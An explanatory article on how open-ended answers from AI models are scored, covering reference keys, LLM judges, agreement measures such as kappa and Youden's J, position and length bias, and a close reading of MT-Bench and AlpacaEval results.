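# Scoring open-ended answers from AI models: reference keys, LLM judges and human graders

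## How open-ended answers are scored and how scorers are compared

Large language models (LLMs) are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers measure what a model can do with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks. A person or a program must mark the answers to produce a score. Marking is easy when the answer is a letter or a whole number, but harder when the model writes a sentence, a summary, a proof or a page of medical advice, because many different texts can be right and nobody can list them all in advance.

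An open-ended answer can be scored in three ways. A program can check it against a reference key, which is a stored correct answer or an automatic test. People can grade it. Or a second language model, called an LLM judge, can grade it using a prompt that describes the task. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) names two advantages of LLM judges: they need little human labour, and they can give reasons for their verdicts. But the three methods often disagree about the same answers. The measured accuracy of the candidate model (the model under test) and its rank among other models can therefore change with the scorer.

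### One question, five scorers

One question in TriviaQA, a large collection of quiz questions, is which Australian Roger Federer beat in the 2003 Wimbledon final. The answer in the reference key is "Mark Philippoussis". A candidate model correctly answers "Federer beat Mark Philippoussis in straight sets".

Exact match marks this answer wrong. The scorer receives two strings, the answer and the key, and passes the answer only if they are identical, usually after ignoring capital letters. It almost never passes a wrong answer (a false accept), but it fails a right one (a false reject) whenever the model adds a word. A looser version, "contains", passes any answer that includes the key. It would pass the sentence about straight sets, but also the wrong answer "It was Lleyton Hewitt, not Mark Philippoussis".

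Multiple choice avoids the problem by changing the task. The candidate model receives the question with, say, four names and returns a letter, which a program can check without error. But a model that would have written "Lleyton Hewitt" in free text may pick Philippoussis because Hewitt is not on the list, or because the other three names belong to Americans. A blind guess is also right one time in four. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to choose among the options without showing it the question, and it did far better than chance on several popular benchmarks.

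Before LLM judges, the standard way to score free text was to count the words it shared with a reference text. BLEU, which IBM researchers published in 2002 for machine translation, counts how many of the answer's words and short word sequences also occur in the reference, and penalizes answers shorter than the reference. ROUGE, a 2004 measure for summaries, mainly counts how much of the reference appears in the answer. Suppose the reference is "Roger Federer defeated Mark Philippoussis in the final". The wrong answer "Roger Federer defeated Lleyton Hewitt in the final" shares six of its eight words with the reference, while the right answer "Philippoussis lost to him" shares only one of its four. The wrong answer therefore scores far higher on both measures. Chandak and colleagues note that such scores correlate only weakly with human judgments.

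In answer matching, a language model receives the question, the reference answer and the candidate's free-text answer, and decides only whether the two answers mean the same thing, even if they are worded differently. It doesn't need to know the subject. But it can misjudge answers when the reference is wrong or lists only one of several right answers. Partial answers are also difficult. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) gave LLM judges the TriviaQA references and sorted 900 answers from a small Llama model by type of error. GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98% of the answers that named a wrong person or thing, but only 34% of those that gave just part of what the question required. Some weaker judges accepted "Yes" and "Sure" as answers to trivia questions. These judges were models from 2023 and 2024, and Chandak and colleagues found that matchers became dependable only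 with later models.

A reference-free judge receives only the question and the answer, so it has to rely on its own knowledge. "Lleyton Hewitt" is a plausible mistake because Hewitt is Australian and had won the title the year before. A judge with the same gap in its knowledge as the candidate will mark it correct. But a reference-free judge can score a poem or a letter of condolence, for which no key exists. It also has the easier job on some tasks with definite answers. If the task is to draw a network that contains a loop, as in an example from Chandak and colleagues, many drawings are correct, and finding a loop in one of them takes less work than checking whether it is the reference network drawn differently.

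### Single scores, comparisons and rubrics

LLM judges also differ in the form of their verdicts. In single-answer judging, the judge reads one answer and returns either a pass or fail or a score, for example from 1 to 10. In a pairwise comparison, it reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) adds a listwise format, in which the judge ranks a set of answers at once. To compare the formats, the paper converts scores and ranks into pairwise preferences and counts how many match the reference preferences.

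A judge that compares two answers doesn't have to decide what a 7 means, but the order in which the answers are presented can affect its verdict. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, showed pairs of answers to 21 judges in both orders and measured how far the share of wins for one position was from 50%. The difference was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19 for the small model Qwen 3 8B. The usual remedy is to judge every pair twice with the order swapped, but evaluators differ in how they combine the two verdicts. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, counted a win only if the same answer won both times and recorded everything else as a tie, while *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* averages the two results.

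The simplest way to rank models from pairwise verdicts is by win rate. A common alternative is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model i a strength s_i and sets the probability that i beats j at s_i / (s_i + s_j). Software finds the strengths that best fit the recorded wins, and these strengths account for some models having faced harder opponents than others.

A rubric is a written list of criteria, often with points, that the grader applies one at a time. For a longer answer about the 2003 final, it might give five points for the right opponent and two for the right score, and subtract three for any false claim. A second person can check these separate judgments more easily than a single vague verdict. Whoever writes the rubric also makes part of the judgment, because strengths that the criteria leave out earn no points. Clear criteria don't guarantee that the judge will apply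 them as written. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) cites evidence that LLM judges often follow their own reading of a criterion and that they confuse qualities such as fluency and relevance.

### Measuring agreement between two scorers

To find out whether a judge can stand in for people, researchers have both mark the same answers. Suppose a human grader and an LLM judge each mark 100 answers pass or fail, with this result:

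| | Human passes | Human fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Judge fails | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Percent agreement is the share of answers to which the two scorers give the same mark, here 85 + 5 out of 100, or 90%. This figure can be misleading, because a program that passed every answer without reading it would also agree with the human on 90 of the 100.

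Chance-corrected measures deal with this. Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement p_e that two graders would reach if each handed out marks at random at their own usual rates:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Both graders pass 90% of answers. By chance they would both pass 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% and both fail 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so p_e is 0.82. Kappa is then 0.08 / 0.18, or 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance, which is what the program that passes everything gets.

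Scott's pi has the same formula but computes p_e from the average of the two graders' pass rates. In the table the rates are equal, so pi is also 0.44. The two measures differ when one grader is more lenient. If the human and the judge each pass 50 of 100 answers and agree on 60, kappa and pi are both 0.20. If the judge instead passes 90 and they still agree on 60, kappa stays at 0.20 even though the judge's pass rate is now 40 points too high, while pi drops to 0.05. Thakur and colleagues used kappa in an early version of their paper but switched to pi because kappa's chance correction adjusts for the difference in leniency, which is part of what they wanted to measure.

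Two error rates show which way the judge errs, which neither coefficient does. The false-accept rate is the share of answers the human failed that the judge passed, and the false-reject rate is the share of answers the human passed that the judge failed. In the table, the judge agrees with the human on 90% of answers, but its false-reject rate is 5 out of 90, about 6%, while its false-accept rate is 5 out of 10, or 50%.

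These rates determine what happens to a model's score, as Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, work out. Let x be a model's true pass rate, a the share of right answers that the judge passes, and b the false-accept rate. The measured pass rate is

y = a·x + b·(1 − x)

and the judge multiplies any true gap between two models by a − b, a quantity that statisticians call Youden's J. For the judge in the table, a is 0.94 and b is 0.5, so J is 0.44. (It equals kappa here only because judge and human pass equally many answers.) Two models with true pass rates of 60% and 80% come out at about 77% and 86%. Both look better than they are, and a gap of twenty points has shrunk to nine. The formula takes for granted that the judge makes errors at the same rates on both models, which fails if it favours one of them.

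Percent agreement and kappa also depend on the share of answers that are right. If the same judge, with the same two error rates, scores 1,000 answers of which the human passes 990, agreement rises to 94% and kappa falls to 0.13. Collot and colleagues therefore recommend balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right answers passed and the share of wrong answers failed, which is 0.72 in both cases. They describe two judges that checked for safety violations in a set where 8.3% of the responses contained one. The judge with 90% accuracy caught 57% of the violations, while the judge with 85% accuracy caught 76%. A program that never flagged anything would have had 91.7% accuracy.

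A raw agreement figure and a kappa need careful comparison even within one paper, because they may cover different items. Norman and colleagues report that a judge with about 85% agreement on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions with human preferences, has a kappa of about 0.48, and they attribute the gap to chance agreement. But their raw figure excludes items that humans called a tie, while their kappa apparently includes them. They also wrongly attribute the gap to evenly balanced labels, which lower chance agreement. With two labels, chance agreement is 0.50 at an even split, compared with 0.82 in the table above. If the three possible verdicts are about equally common, a kappa of 0.48 corresponds to agreement on roughly 65% of all items.

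When graders give points, researchers usually report a correlation. Pearson's r measures how closely the judge's scores follow a straight line when plotted against the human's, and Spearman's rho does the same with ranks. A judge that always gives two points more than the human has a perfect correlation, even though their scores never match. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 judges in two stages. Thirty-six reached a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores, but only 27 also passed the second stage, which compared their kappa with that of the human graders, who averaged 0.80 among themselves. Of those 27, 23 fell within the human range and four above it. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) found a common pattern behind such gaps between correlation and agreement in three judges of image-and-text tasks, which all gave bad answers too many points and the best answers too few.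 The same marks can look strong or mediocre depending on the measure. In *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (2025), judges reached up to 79% agreement with people, while kappa ranged from 0.34 to 0.44 and Spearman's rho from 0.50 to 0.62.

### Agreement on answers and agreement on rankings

A scorer can misjudge many single answers and still rank models well, which is often what people need from a benchmark. Thakur and colleagues had humans and automatic scorers mark nine models' answers to 400 trivia questions. The "contains" rule had a pi of only 0.64 with the human marks, but its ranking of the models had a Spearman correlation of 0.99 with the human ranking. Llama-3 70B, as a judge, had one of the highest pi values, 0.88, but ranked the models slightly less well. The rule made errors at similar rates for all nine models, so the errors had little effect on the ranking.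 The models also ranged widely in ability, from a small Llama 2 model to GPT-4 Turbo, which made them easier to rank than closely matched models would be.

A judge can also agree closely with a human grader and still rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose model A answers 82 of 100 questions correctly and model B answers 80. The judge agrees with the human on all but six answers: it fails three right answers from A and passes three wrong ones from B. Agreement over the 200 answers is 97% and kappa is 0.90, better than most published judges, yet the judge scores A at 79 and B at 83. When two models are close, a small bias toward one of them can be enough to reverse their ranking. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner and colleagues, 2025) names self-preference, a judge's tendency to rate its own model's output above equally good output from other models, as one bias that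 distorts comparisons. *JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) argues that testing a judge on single responses, without regard to which system wrote them, misses things that matter for ranking systems.

Han and Kim measured both kinds of agreement on the same data. Five current judges compared 4,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. To compare rankings, Han and Kim used Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs of systems that two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs (36 for nine systems).

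| Judge | Kappa with the human votes | Tau with the human ranking | Pairs in the opposite order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 of 36 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 of 36 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 of 36 |

A kappa of 0.30 is poor by any usual standard, yet it went with a ranking close to the human one because the study had about 120 comparisons for each pair of systems it matched. Over that many comparisons, disagreements that favor neither system cancel out, but a consistent bias toward one system remains however many verdicts are collected. With 25 verdicts per pair, Flash-Lite reliably favored the same system as the human graders on 22 of the 23 pairs where the human preference was clearest. GPT-6 Luna failed to do so on 16 of the 23 at every sample size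 the study tried, up to 100 verdicts.

Rankings can change with the judge, though how much depends on the test. *CyclicJudge* (2026) had five judges score the same models on MT-Bench, and three different models came first depending on the judge. On a second benchmark, MindEval, four of the five judges ranked the models in the same order. How well a judge performs also depends on the test. Among the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues compared, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth by kappa on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, where one of the two answers is objectively correct. Bavaresco and colleagues (2025) recommend checking a judge against human marks on a task before using it for that task.

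### Where the human marks come from

All the formulas above assume that the human grades are correct, but those grades depend on the rules the graders follow. Thakur and colleagues told their graders to mark an answer wrong if it was less specific than the reference ("December" for "December 20"), and to accept extra information as long as it was not false. Under those rules, three graders matched their majority vote on 98.5% of answers. Chandak and colleagues graded the answers themselves, using web search and calculators, and allowed numerical answers an error of up to 1%. Accepting "December" would have raised the pass rates for the same answers and changed the error rates for the same judge.

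Human grades depend on who does the grading and what instructions they follow, so a low kappa can reflect noise in the grades as well as faults in the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) collected ten studies with kappas between 0.59 and 0.88, far above anything in the Arena data, where the human standard is only one vote by one user. The three cheapest judges in the Arena data, from three different companies, all disagreed with the voter on 15.8% of the comparisons in which none of them declared a tie. If their disagreements had been independent, the figure would have been 3.5%. The judges may share a bias, or the voter may have picked the worse answer, and Han and Kim could not tell which from a single vote. More votes would help but would not remove every difference between people, and experts and crowd workers can grade the same texts differently. Whoever evaluates a judge then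 has to decide whether it should match the majority or the whole spread of opinion. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) proves that two definitions of agreement can rank the same two judges in opposite orders unless the scores they give always rise and fall together.

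## MT-Bench and the claim of 80 percent agreement with people

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023) is the source of the most quoted figure about LLM judges. The paper compared the verdicts of GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, with those of people who had read the same chatbot answers. Its abstract reports "over 80% agreement, the same level of agreement between humans". That figure excludes the comparisons in which GPT-4 or the human voter recorded a tie, about a third of the total. With ties included, GPT-4 and the human voters agreed 66% of the time.

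### The questions, the models and the voters

MT-Bench has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, math, coding, science, and the humanities. Each question has two turns. One question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Another asks for the value of a polynomial at one point, then for its roots. Zheng and colleagues wrote the set because existing benchmarks mostly required short answers and could barely distinguish a chatbot from the base model it was built from, even when users strongly preferred the chatbot.

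Six models answered the questions. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude-v1 were commercial chatbots. LLaMA-13B was a base model from Meta, trained only to continue text, and Alpaca-13B and Vicuna-13B were versions of it trained further on instructions or conversations. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. They earned $20 for 20 questions and together cast about 3,000 votes. Their instructions were to use the tie button sparingly, and for some math and reasoning questions they could see a reference solution.

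GPT-4 compared the same answers in pairs, with each pair shown in both orders. It also scored answers individually from 1 to 10, and Zheng and colleagues converted those scores into preferences.

A second sample of 3,000 votes came from Chatbot Arena, the same group's voting website. It covered nine models and votes from 2,114 internet addresses. Visitors to the site ask whatever they like and vote unpaid, so the sample is closer to everyday use, but nobody controls the questions or checks the voters.

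### What the 85 percent leaves out

Zheng and colleagues defined agreement as the probability that two randomly chosen judges, for example GPT-4 and one human voter, give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. These are the MT-Bench results for GPT-4 in pairwise mode, with the number of votes in brackets:

| Votes counted | Turn | GPT-4 with humans | Humans with each other | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
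| All | First | 66% (1,343) | 63% (721) | 33% |
| All | Second | 66% (1,325) | 67% (707) | 33% |
| Without ties | First | 85% (859) | 81% (479) | 50% |
| Without ties | Second | 85% (864) | 82% (474) | 50% |

The "without ties" figure also leaves out cases in which GPT-4 changed its verdict when the order of the answers changed, because the study counted those as ties. On first turns, excluding ties drops 484 of 1,343 votes, or 36%. The percentages imply that GPT-4 and the voter both recorded a tie in only about a third of the dropped votes. In the rest, one chose a winner and the other didn't. Anyone who wants to know whether two models are equally good needs the dropped votes.

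Chance agreement rises too, from one in three to one in two, because only two verdicts remain. Corrected for chance in the same way as Cohen's kappa, first-turn agreement between GPT-4 and humans is 0.49 with ties and 0.70 without. So even after allowing for chance, GPT-4 and people agree more on the pairs where both see a winner.

The table doesn't show that GPT-4 agrees with people better than people agree with each other. GPT-4's largest lead, 85% against 81%, is within the sampling error for this many votes, and agreement between humans is a point higher on second turns when ties are included. The human figures are also based on fewer cases, since many comparisons had only one voter. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) found two or more human ratings for only 761 of the roughly 2,400 comparisons in the MT-Bench data.

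Dropping the ties also hides how much judges differ. With ties, Claude-v1 agreed with humans on 54% of first-turn votes, well below GPT-4. Without ties it reached 85%, the same as GPT-4, but on only 648 of 1,341 votes. The Arena sample has the same pattern:

| Judge | Agreement with all votes | Agreement without ties | Share of votes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 64% | 87% | 63% |
| GPT-3.5 | 54% | 83% | 51% |
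| Claude-v1 | 53% | 84% | 48% |

A judge that gives a stable verdict only on easy pairs can score well on this measure, because the hard pairs drop out.

Human agreement is also easier to beat than it seems. Suppose three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three possible pairs of voters agrees, so human agreement is 33%. A judge that picks A agrees with two of the three voters, or 67%, just by siding with the majority. Zheng and colleagues point this out and calculate how often the majority verdict agrees with individual voters. On first turns, it does so 81% of the time with ties and 90% without, the most that any judge could reach on these votes. GPT-4 is 15 points below that maximum with ties and 5 points below it without.

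When a voter disagreed with GPT-4, the website showed GPT-4's explanation and asked whether it was reasonable. Voters said yes in 75% of cases, and in 34% they were willing to change their vote. Zheng and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 may help people judge better. But the voters saw only GPT-4's side, so the result could also mean that a fluent explanation persuades people whether or not it is right.

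### Why close models are harder to compare

Zheng and colleagues found that agreement was higher when the two models' win rates were further apart. With ties excluded, it rose from about 70% for the closest pairs to nearly 100% for the most distant.

When GPT-4's answer is compared with one from LLaMA-13B, the weaker answer often repeats itself or ignores the question, and almost any reader will notice. Two good answers are more likely to differ in ways that people value differently. For example, one may have more detail and the other a clearer structure. When answers are close in quality, irrelevant features such as their order also have more influence on the verdict. In a separate test, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 98.8% of comparisons between GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-13B, but for only 67.5% of those between GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1.

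The overall 85% is therefore an average over easy and hard pairs, and it would have been lower if the six models had been closely matched. This matters because people usually use LLM judges to compare models of similar strength, such as two versions of the same product.

Suppose people prefer model A to model B in 55% of comparisons, and the judge agrees with them 70% of the time and is equally likely to err in either direction. The judge's win rate for A is then 0.7 × 0.55 + 0.3 × 0.45, or 52%, so A's lead shrinks from ten points to four. Detecting that lead takes about six times as many comparisons as it would with human verdicts. MT-Bench has only 160 turns, so the standard error of a win rate is about four points. A judge with 70% agreement can still be useful, but only on a larger benchmark.

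### Answer order and the swap

Zheng and colleagues tested for position bias, a judge's tendency to prefer an answer because of its position in the prompt. They had GPT-3.5 answer every first-turn question twice, then had each judge compare the two answers in both orders. The answers were usually very similar, so a judge had little reason to prefer either.

| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer |
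|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |

The prompt told the judges to ignore the order, but that evidently wasn't enough. Changing the names of the two assistants in the prompt raised Claude-v1's consistency to 56.2%, so part of its bias was toward the label "Assistant A". Consistency also varied by type of question, at 86% on math and coding but only 36% on the humanities.

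Zheng and colleagues therefore based all their agreement figures on judging each pair in both orders. They counted a win only if the same answer won both times, and a tie otherwise. This stops the order from deciding a winner, but it doubles the number of judgments and can't recover the verdict an unbiased judge would have given. A strongly biased judge produces many ties. The alternative is to judge each pair once and assign the positions at random. The bias then helps both models equally over many comparisons, but single verdicts remain unreliable.

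A judge can become more consistent without becoming more accurate. When Zheng and colleagues put three examples of good judgments into the prompt, GPT-4's consistency rose from 65.0% to 77.5%, but its agreement with humans stayed about the same. With GPT-3.5, the examples moved the bias from the first answer to the second.

Later studies found that position bias differs between judges and changes with the task. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), whose paper is called *Judging the Judges* like the one by Thakur and colleagues, tested 15 judges on MT-Bench and on DevBench, a set of software development tasks. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each chose the same winner in both orders for 82% of MT-Bench pairs, and Claude 3 Haiku did so for 57%. On DevBench, Haiku's rate fell to 23%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had almost no preference for either position on MT-Bench, but leaned toward the second answer on DevBench.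 Answer length had little effect on consistency, but the difference in quality between the answers had a large effect, as in the 2023 study.

Some changes of verdict are random, since a model can give different outputs for the same prompt. Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three open models on MT-Bench three times each with identical prompts. Even the most stable, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of the comparisons. Shi and colleagues also repeated prompts, and their strongest judges gave their most common verdict at least 95% of the time, so randomness can't explain much of those judges' position bias.

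Newer models are, on average, less affected by the order of the answers. Norman and colleagues measured how often 17 judges changed their verdict on MT-Bench when the order changed. The rate ranged from 3.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 18.9% for the small model Qwen 3 8B, with an average of 9.9%. On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, the average was 17.3%, and GPT-4o-mini's rate was 38.0%, up from 12.7% on MT-Bench. Qwen 3 8B was also the most consistent judge when given the same prompt again. Rerunning a judge in one fixed order can't reveal position bias, because a judge that always picks the first answer gives the same verdict every time.

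Position bias remains large when the answers are close and the judge has to choose. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models summarize 200 science articles from the *Guardian* at nearly equal length, and had four judges compare the summaries in pairs, with no ties allowed. When the order of the two summaries was swapped, the judges picked the same position again, and therefore a different summary, for between 24% and 53% of the pairs. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and prompt layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article, which was the first summary when the article came before them and the second when it came after.

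A judge that looks neutral on one task can be badly biased on another. In Norman and colleagues' test on MT-Bench, the share of wins Claude Haiku 4.5 gave to one position was only 4 percentage points from an even split. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested the same model on SummEval, a collection of news summaries. The model chose the same position in both orders for 795 pairs, and in 794 of them it chose the second position. On the same data, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only a slight preference for the second position.

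Zarei and colleagues reduced the problem by letting the judge answer "Equal" and having it reflect on each criterion before deciding, which together cut disagreement between the orders by 44% to 65%. Part of that gain comes from judges answering "Equal", which is reasonable when two summaries are equally good but doesn't help someone who needs to know which is better. The study had no human preferences to compare with, so it measured consistency, not accuracy.

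### Padded lists and wrong arithmetic

Two smaller tests in the 2023 study tried to mislead the judges through the content of the answers. For the first, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the list without adding information, and put the new version in front of the old one. A list of five points became a list of ten that said everything twice. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded answer in 91.3% of cases, GPT-4 in 8.7%. (The next section returns to length bias, and to self-preference, which the study had too little data to confirm.)

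In the second test, GPT-4 compared answers by LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B to ten math questions. It judged each pair of answers in both orders, for a total of 20 judgments. A judgment failed if GPT-4 marked a wrong answer as correct.

With the default prompt, GPT-4 failed 14 times out of 20, often on problems that it could solve. One question asked for the total price of five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45. The two candidate answers were $115 and $295. GPT-4 correctly wrote out 100 + 90 + 90, but gave the sum as 295 and judged the second answer right. When asked the question on its own, it gave the correct total of $280. The wrong answer in the prompt had apparently influenced its arithmetic.

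Telling GPT-4 to solve the problem itself before grading reduced the failures to 6 in 20. GPT-4 still sometimes copied a candidate's mistake into its own solution, because the prompt included the candidates' answers. Zheng and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 solve each problem in a separate session and gave it that solution as a reference when it judged, which reduced the failures to 3 in 20.

In this early test of reference-guided marking, the judge, GPT-4, wrote its own reference answers. The method improved its marking without giving it new knowledge, so it can't help with problems that GPT-4 gets wrong when working alone. Later researchers did find errors in MT-Bench's reference answers. Ten questions are too few to estimate the failure rates precisely, but the difference between 14 and 3 is unlikely to be due to chance.

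### Judge scores and the MMLU key

Zheng and colleagues also compared GPT-4's scores with key-based scoring. They tested several models built on LLaMA on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, and on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scored each of the 160 turns from 1 to 10.

| Model | MMLU, % correct | MT-Bench score from GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 35.2 | 2.74 |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0 | 2.61 |
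| Vicuna-7B, trained on 3,000 selected conversations | 37.3 | 5.95 |
| Vicuna-7B, trained on all conversations | 47.1 | 6.00 |
| Vicuna-13B, trained on all conversations | 52.1 | 6.39 |
| GPT-4 | 86.4 | 8.99 |

GPT-4 scores highest on both measures, but the smaller models rank differently on each. LLaMA-13B scored nearly 12 points higher than LLaMA-7B on MMLU but slightly lower with the judge. Training LLaMA-7B on 3,000 conversations more than doubled its judge score but raised its MMLU score by only two points. Training it on the full set instead added almost ten more points on MMLU and almost nothing to the judge score. Someone choosing between LLaMA-13B and the Vicuna trained on 3,000 conversations would pick LLaMA-13B based on MMLU and Vicuna based on the judge score.

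Both measures can be right. One of the paper's examples begins with an MMLU question about what happens when the US central bank buys bonds. LLaMA-13B correctly replied that the money supply increases. When asked for three examples of how this affects daily life, it mostly repeated that answer, while Vicuna-13B explained the effects on interest rates, inflation and jobs. The multiple-choice key covers only the first reply, and a chatbot user would care about both.

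But the judge scores may overstate the improvement. The 3,000 conversations were with GPT-4, which was also the judge. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a small set of conversations can quickly teach a model a style that GPT-4 prefers. They expected people to like that style too, but report no separate human votes for the Vicuna trained on only those conversations. They recommend using both kinds of benchmark.

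### How later researchers use the figure

The 2023 numbers are now widely used for comparison. *MindTailor* (2026), a paper on emotional support by chatbots, compares the human agreement rates of 63% with ties and 81% without to the rates at which its LLM judges agree with one another, which are 66% to 76% with ties and 82% to 91% without. Reporting both versions is better than quoting only the higher one. But the human rates come from graduate students comparing answers to general questions, and people may agree more or less often about what comforts someone in distress. LLM judges can also agree with one another because they share a bias.

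The figure is also of little use for choosing a judge. The 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested, released between 2024 and 2026, all agreed with MT-Bench's voters on 79% to 85% of the comparisons where the voter had a preference. This count is slightly stricter than the 2023 one because it treats a judge's tie as a miss. On JudgeBench, the same judges ranged from 65% to 96%. The newest models were much better at recognising correct answers but hardly better at predicting the votes, probably because the voters disagree among themselves, which limits how well any judge can match them.

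A fair comparison with human agreement also has to measure people and judges against the same target. Many studies measure how well the judge matches the median of several human ratings, then compare that with how well individual raters match each other. The median is less noisy than one person's rating, so the judge has the easier task. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) instead held out one rater at a time and measured how well that person matched the median of the others. They applied this to three sets of human ratings from software engineering, covering code summaries, descriptions of code changes and code readability. On all three, the judge that the original study had found best fell below the human baseline overall. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not consistently improve on those older judges.

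## AlpacaEval and judges that favour longer answers or their own

AlpacaEval, which researchers at Stanford released in 2023, scores each chatbot by how often an LLM judge prefers its answers to those of a fixed baseline model. The judge sees no reference answers. An early version of Tatsu Lab's *AlpacaEval Leaderboard* carried a warning that GPT-4 and Claude might favour longer outputs. The group took a year to publish a correction for length. It is harder to establish whether judges also favour their own answers, and studies from 2026 still reach conflicting conclusions.

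### A win rate against one baseline

AlpacaEval has 805 instructions, chosen to resemble what visitors typed into a demo of the Alpaca chatbot. A baseline model and the candidate model both answer each one. A judge model then reads the two answers in random order and returns the probability that the candidate's is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities. If the judge returned 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2 on three instructions, the win rate would be 50%, which is also what the baseline scores against itself. The first baseline was text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. GPT-4 Turbo was both the baseline and the judge by the time Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues studied the benchmark in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024).

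AlpacaEval's developers had left length alone because people showed a similar preference for longer answers in their data. But once the benchmark became a public leaderboard, model builders had a reason to exploit that preference. Dubois and colleagues measured how much they could gain by asking the same models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. These are the win rates in percent, before and after the length correction:

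| Model | Concise: raw | Concise: corrected | Standard: raw | Standard: corrected | Detailed: raw | Detailed: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |

One sentence in the prompt changed GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate by 41 points. Claude 2.1 matched GPT-4 under the standard prompt but scored nearly nine points higher when only Claude was asked for detail. Replies with no useful content could also raise the win rate.

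### Predicting the win rate at equal length

Dubois and colleagues corrected the win rate with a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. Slightly simplified, their formula for the probability that the candidate wins on one instruction is

P(win) = logistic(q + φ · tanh(d / σ) + g)

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−t)), turns any number t into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. Here q is the difference in quality between the candidate and the baseline. In the length term, d is the candidate's answer length minus the baseline's, σ is the standard deviation of these differences, and φ measures how strongly length affects the verdict for this candidate. The function tanh levels off at −1 and 1, so extra text counts for less when the candidate's answer is already much longer than the baseline's. The term g accounts for some instructions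 being harder for the baseline than others.

Dubois and colleagues first fit a joint regression over all the models on the leaderboard to estimate the difficulty of each instruction. They then hold those values fixed and fit a separate regression for each model, estimating its other coefficients from the judge's 805 verdicts, so a new entry doesn't change the scores of older ones. To get the corrected win rate, they set d to zero, which removes the length term, and average the predicted probabilities over all 805 instructions.

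Suppose a model with q = −0.39 and φ = 0.66 answers an instruction of average difficulty, where g is zero. Its answer is one standard deviation shorter than the baseline's. Since tanh(−1) is −0.76, the length term is −0.50 and the total is −0.89, which gives the model a 29% chance of winning. Without the length term, the total is −0.39 and the chance rises to 40%.

I chose these coefficients to match the leaderboard figures for Claude 3 Opus, whose win rate rose from 29.0% to 40.4%.

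Its answers averaged 1,388 characters, compared with 2,049 for GPT-4 Turbo. An open model from the company Snorkel, whose answers averaged 2,616 characters, fell from 34.9% to 30.0%. The correction reversed the order of the two models.

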